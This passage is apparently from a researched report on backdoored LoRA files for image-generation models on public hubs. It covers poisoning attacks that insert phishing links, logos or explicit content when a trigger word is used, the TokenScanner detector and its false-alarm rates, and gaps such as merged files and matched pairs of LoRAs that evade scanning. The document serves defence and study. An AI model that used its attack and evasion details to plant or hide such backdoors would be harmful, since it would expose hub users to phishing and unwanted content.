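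Ordinary pictures from the poisoned files showed few other signs of the backdoor. Chen and colleagues collected 1,200 ratings, from 0 to 10, of how similar two pictures were in style. Pairs from the same clean LoRA averaged 8.13. On Civitai, pairs with one picture from a clean LoRA and one from a poisoned LoRA averaged between 7.2 and 9.0, depending on the LoRA. When people chose the better-looking picture of a pair, the poisoned LoRA won between 40% and 60% of the time, with ties counting as half a win. A reviewer who looks only at ordinary pictures is therefore unlikely to find the backdoor.

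The upload checks missed the files, but Chen and colleagues deleted them as soon as the tests ended, so the trial doesn't show whether a later rescan or a user's report would have caught them. Chen and colleagues make no claim about either. A public page might also get closer review than a private one.

The pilot that drew more than 100 downloads in a day used only harmless lookalikes, which Chen and colleagues later removed. No experiment has offered the public a poisoned file, and doing so would have been unethical. The claim that a poisoned file would spread is therefore inferred from the popularity of harmless ones.

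Before publishing, Chen and colleagues twice sent the safety teams of both hubs descriptions of the attacks and working examples. Both hubs acknowledged the findings, but neither described a detailed plan to deal with them. Chen and colleagues offer their attack code only to verified researchers and hub security teams.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Liu and Zhang report a malicious image LoRA that a stranger had uploaded to a public hub. The researchers made the backdoored files in their tests themselves. The published research on these attacks seems to contain no confirmed case of such an upload.

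This is weak evidence that no such files exist, since the hubs don't test for them and victims have little chance of recognizing them. The closest thing to a survey is Liu and Zhang's scan of 840 popular public LoRAs. Their scanner flagged 92 files, but they do not report testing the suspicious words it found in them. Any figure for the share of LoRAs with backdoors is therefore an assumption.

### Ten backdoored files in ten thousand

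Suppose again that one file in a thousand is backdoored, so a hub with 10,000 LoRAs has 10 backdoored files and 9,990 clean ones. Liu and Zhang give the scanner's error rates at three thresholds. Applying those rates to this hub gives the following averages.

| Threshold | Backdoored files flagged | Clean files flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15% of clean reference files | 9.7 | 1,451 | 0.7% |
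| Top 10% (default) | 9.7 | 1,094 | 0.9% |
| Top 5% | 8.4 | 523 | 1.6% |

A hub that deleted every file flagged at the default threshold would remove over a thousand clean uploads to catch about ten backdoored ones. The loosest threshold adds 357 false alarms and catches almost no additional backdoored files. The strictest halves the false alarms but misses one more backdoored file.

The assumed rate of backdoored files strongly affects the last column but barely changes the number of false alarms. If 100 of the 10,000 files were backdoored, about 8% of flags would be correct, and if only one was, fewer than one in a thousand would be. The scanner would flag between 1,084 and 1,095 clean files in either case, so a hub can plan the work of checking flagged files without knowing how common the attack is.

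At the assumed rate, half of the scanner's flags would be correct only if its false positive rate fell to about 0.1%, roughly a hundredth of what it is now. Showing that a scanner had reached that level would require testing about 3,000 clean files without a false alarm, and Liu and Zhang's test had 840.

A pass changes the probability that a file is backdoored by a larger factor than a flag does. Before the scan, a random file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being backdoored. A flag raises that to about 1 in 114, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 26,000. These figures assume that the backdoored files on the hub resemble the ones in the test. The detection rate varies by attack. Apart from VillanDiffusion, the scanner missed files only in the concept hijacking setting, where it missed 5 of 120. Concept hijacking is one of the attacks aimed at ordinary users, whom a hub can protect more easily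 than they can protect themselves.

The scan would take very little compute. At 0.4 seconds per file, scanning 10,000 LoRAs that change only the U-Net would take 67 minutes. At 3.4 seconds per file, scanning 10,000 LoRAs with text-encoder changes would take about nine and a half hours. Loading and setup would add some time.

### Drawing pictures for the flagged files

Liu and Zhang intend the scanner's list of candidate words for further testing, which a hub could automate. For each flagged file, the hub would generate pictures using the top five words. Those five nearly always include the trigger or a piece of it, so trying them all would usually set off the backdoor.

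The pictures have to cover several cases, because some triggers work much better with the LoRA's activation word and others without it. The hub also needs to know what the base model draws for the same word. A reasonable test, with the LoRA at its recommended strength or higher, might use:

- ten pictures with the candidate word alone and the LoRA loaded;
- ten with the candidate word, the activation word and the LoRA;
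- ten with the candidate word and no LoRA.

That makes 30 pictures per word and 150 per file. The 1,104 files flagged at the default threshold would need about 166,000 pictures, or 46 hours on one graphics card at a picture a second. The strictest threshold would cut this to 22 hours.

At half a minute per file, one person could check the pictures for all 1,104 files in about nine hours, which is manageable for an existing collection. The work for new uploads depends on the hub. LibLib's 261 new LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a month would lead to about 29 false alarms, which would take about 15 minutes to review. If Civitai scanned all 868,069 LoRAs that its users reportedly trained in one month, it would have to review around 95,000 files, requiring about five full-time reviewers and six graphics cards. The actual workload would be lower, since many of those LoRAs probably never had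 a public page.

### Who judges the pictures

Some hidden content is easy to recognize. If the prompt "cool car" produces a cat, anyone can see that something is wrong. Sexual and gory images break the rules of most hubs regardless of why a LoRA produces them, and software can find most of them. Chen and colleagues' software detected 99.0% of the gory images. It did less well on sexual ones, but it would almost certainly recognize several out of ten pictures of a sexual target.

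A logo is harder to detect. GPT-4o recognized nearly all the Nike logos in Chen and colleagues' tests, but it was checking for a target they had chosen. A hub doesn't know which brand to look for, or whether the target is a brand at all, so its reviewer has the vaguer task of judging whether anything in the pictures doesn't belong.

It is often unclear whether a logo in a picture is an advertisement, because real clothes have logos. With one of five harmless LoRAs loaded, DreamShaper drew a Nike logo for "sportswear" in 4.4% to 11% of pictures. A LoRA of a football player may also draw the sponsor on his shirt, which is an accurate depiction rather than an advertisement.

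Making several pictures for each word helps separate these cases. A hub could investigate a word only if the same unrequested item appears in at least five of ten pictures. Even at the 13.8% rate of DreamShaper without a LoRA, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A poisoned LoRA that adds the logo to more than 90% of pictures would almost never produce it in fewer than five. The ten pictures made without the LoRA would show whether the base model is responsible.

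Web addresses are a different problem, because the attacker can make one look like it belongs. Chen and colleagues placed their link where a watermark or an advertisement would normally go. They also describe two plausible uses they did not test. In one, a LoRA in the style of a video game adds a QR code that offers free game currency. In the other, a LoRA for architects adds a link to a pack of high-resolution textures. A reviewer might reasonably take either one for an honest promotion by the LoRA's maker.

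The hub can avoid guessing the maker's intentions by requiring disclosure. If a LoRA adds a web address or QR code to its images and its page doesn't mention this, the hub can reject the file whether or not the link is dangerous. Text-recognition software can find most addresses, so a person would only have to check the result. The same rule could apply to logos, though makers would have more grounds to dispute those rejections.

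Even careful reviewers will misjudge some of the flagged files. If they wrongly condemned 1% of the 1,094 harmless ones, they would accuse about 11 innocent makers, alongside the makers of at most ten backdoored files. So when a result looks suspicious, a hub should temporarily hide the file and ask its maker to explain the word before considering whether to delete the file and ban the account.

### Turning up the strength

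Tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that a hub could check a LoRA without a scanner or a trigger by generating pictures at higher strengths. The researchers varied the strength of four phishing LoRAs and recorded how often the link appeared in pictures when the prompts contained the activation word but no trigger. At a strength of 1.0, the link appeared in 2% of pictures for each of the four. At 1.2, it appeared in 10%, 16%, 18% and 34%. With the LoRA "line", the rate reached 66% at 1.5.

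Chen and colleagues present these numbers as a measure of stealth, but a hub could use the effect to expose phishing links. Fifty ordinary pictures at a strength of 1.2 would include at least one link more than 99% of the time, even for the LoRA with the 10% rate. Checking 10,000 files this way would take half a million pictures, or just under six days on one card.

The check would miss most other targets. At strength 1.2, logos appeared in at most 6% of the untriggered pictures, sexual images in at most 10% and gore in at most 4%. An attacker could also train the file to keep the target out of untriggered pictures at higher strengths. Nobody seems to have tested the check on a wider range of LoRAs, but it takes little compute and doesn't depend on a vocabulary scan.

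### Other models and merged files

Liu and Zhang did not test their scanner on SDXL, Flux or Stable Diffusion 3, although people share LoRAs for all of these.

SDXL should be the easiest to add, since it still has a U-Net with cross-attention. It joins the vectors from its two text encoders into one longer vector, so a scan would have to run both encoders. The hub would also need a new set of clean SDXL files for comparison, because the threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't show how concentrated the responses in a normal SDXL LoRA are.

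The scanner needs more work to handle Flux and Stable Diffusion 3. Its calculation relies on every layer receiving the same vector for a word, as in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 process the words and the picture together in shared attention layers, so a word's vector changes from layer to layer. Hunyuan-DiT and SANA are closer to the older design because they keep separate cross-attention layers, so the good results on them are limited evidence that the scanner would work on Flux.

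Two file formats add smaller gaps, though both were rare in Hugging Face's sample of image-generation files. A LoCon can also change the U-Net's convolutional layers, which process neighboring points of the picture together, and a scan of keys and values would miss those changes. A DoRA rescales the base model's weights as well as adding to them, so a scanner would need the base model to work out the full change.

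Merged files are probably the largest gap. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 search of Civitai for "lora merge" that returned 20,802 results. Their backdoors survived repeated merging at equal weights. Liu and Zhang don't report a test on merged LoRAs.

A merge could hide a trigger from the scanner without weakening it. Suppose, in a made-up example, that five words score 10 in a poisoned LoRA and the rest score 1, so the top five make up 0.77 of the top twenty's total. The user then merges in, at full strength, a second LoRA that covers several characters and costumes, which raises the next fifteen words to 4. The trigger scores as high as before, but the ratio drops to 0.45, which might be normal for a clean file. Merging with a LoRA that has one diffuse style might lower the ratio much less.

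Many people also upload complete models with LoRAs already merged into them. To scan one of these, a hub would have to subtract the base model's weights, so it would need to know which model the maker started from. If the maker merged several models, the difference would include changes from all of them.

### Two files that work together

Checking one file at a time can easily miss an attack that needs two. *LoRango* reports that its matched pairs of LoRAs produced the hidden content nearly every time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, while either file alone almost never did. A hub that generated thousands of images with each file separately would see only the content advertised on the two model pages.

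Testing every combination is impractical. A set of 10,000 files contains 49,995,000 pairs (10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2). Generating one image per pair would take a year and seven months on a single GPU, and ten images per pair would take almost 16 years. Each new upload would add another 10,000 pairs, and finding attacks that need three files would mean testing about 167 billion combinations.

Most of these pairs don't matter, because an attacker needs victims who load both files. A hub could test only pairs made for the same base model that come from one account or whose pages recommend each other. An attacker could use two accounts and let users discover the combination, but then fewer people would load the pair. Operators of image-generation websites have better information, since they can see which LoRAs their users have combined.

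### What a hub, a generation service and a user can do

A hub could start by scanning its most popular LoRAs, since they account for a large share of downloads and the damage from a hidden trigger grows with the number of downloads. "Bichu", one of the LoRAs that Chen and colleagues imitated, has 1.1 million downloads. Scanning the thousand most downloaded files for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would produce about 110 flags, which one person could review in an hour once the pictures were ready. The hub could then require the same check before a new file appears in its lists of popular LoRAs.

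Chen and colleagues recommend that hubs trace where merged files come from. If a hub records which LoRAs went into a merge, it can find the affected files when one of those LoRAs turns out to be backdoored. The hub could also generate some preview pictures itself, at the recommended strength and above it. Neither step requires a new "safe" label, which would overstate what a scan with these gaps can show.

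A service that generates pictures can also run checks after a user types a prompt. It can run a prompt-level detector in about a millisecond and filter the finished pictures for nudity and gore. Checking them for web addresses would also be useful, because Chen and colleagues' phishing pictures came from the hubs' own services. The service can also test a combination of LoRAs the first time anyone uses it, which is the most practical defense against matched pairs.

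A user who downloads a LoRA should choose a safetensors file, which protects the computer from malicious code, though the LoRA can still contain a backdoor that alters the pictures. Users also have reason to be wary of a free copy of a LoRA that its maker sells, because Chen and colleagues propose using such copies to attract victims. Users should not follow a web address or QR code that appears in a generated picture.

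Users with some programming experience can also run part of TokenScanner themselves, because it needs a collection of clean LoRAs to decide whether to flag a file but not to rank the words. For a LoRA that changes only the U-Net or only the text encoder, a user can calculate the scores and try the top five words in prompts. A LoRA that changes both produces two lists to try. The full test of 150 pictures takes two and a half minutes at one picture a second. Unlike a hub's reviewer, the user knows what they wanted the LoRA to draw and can delete the file without justifying it to anyone.
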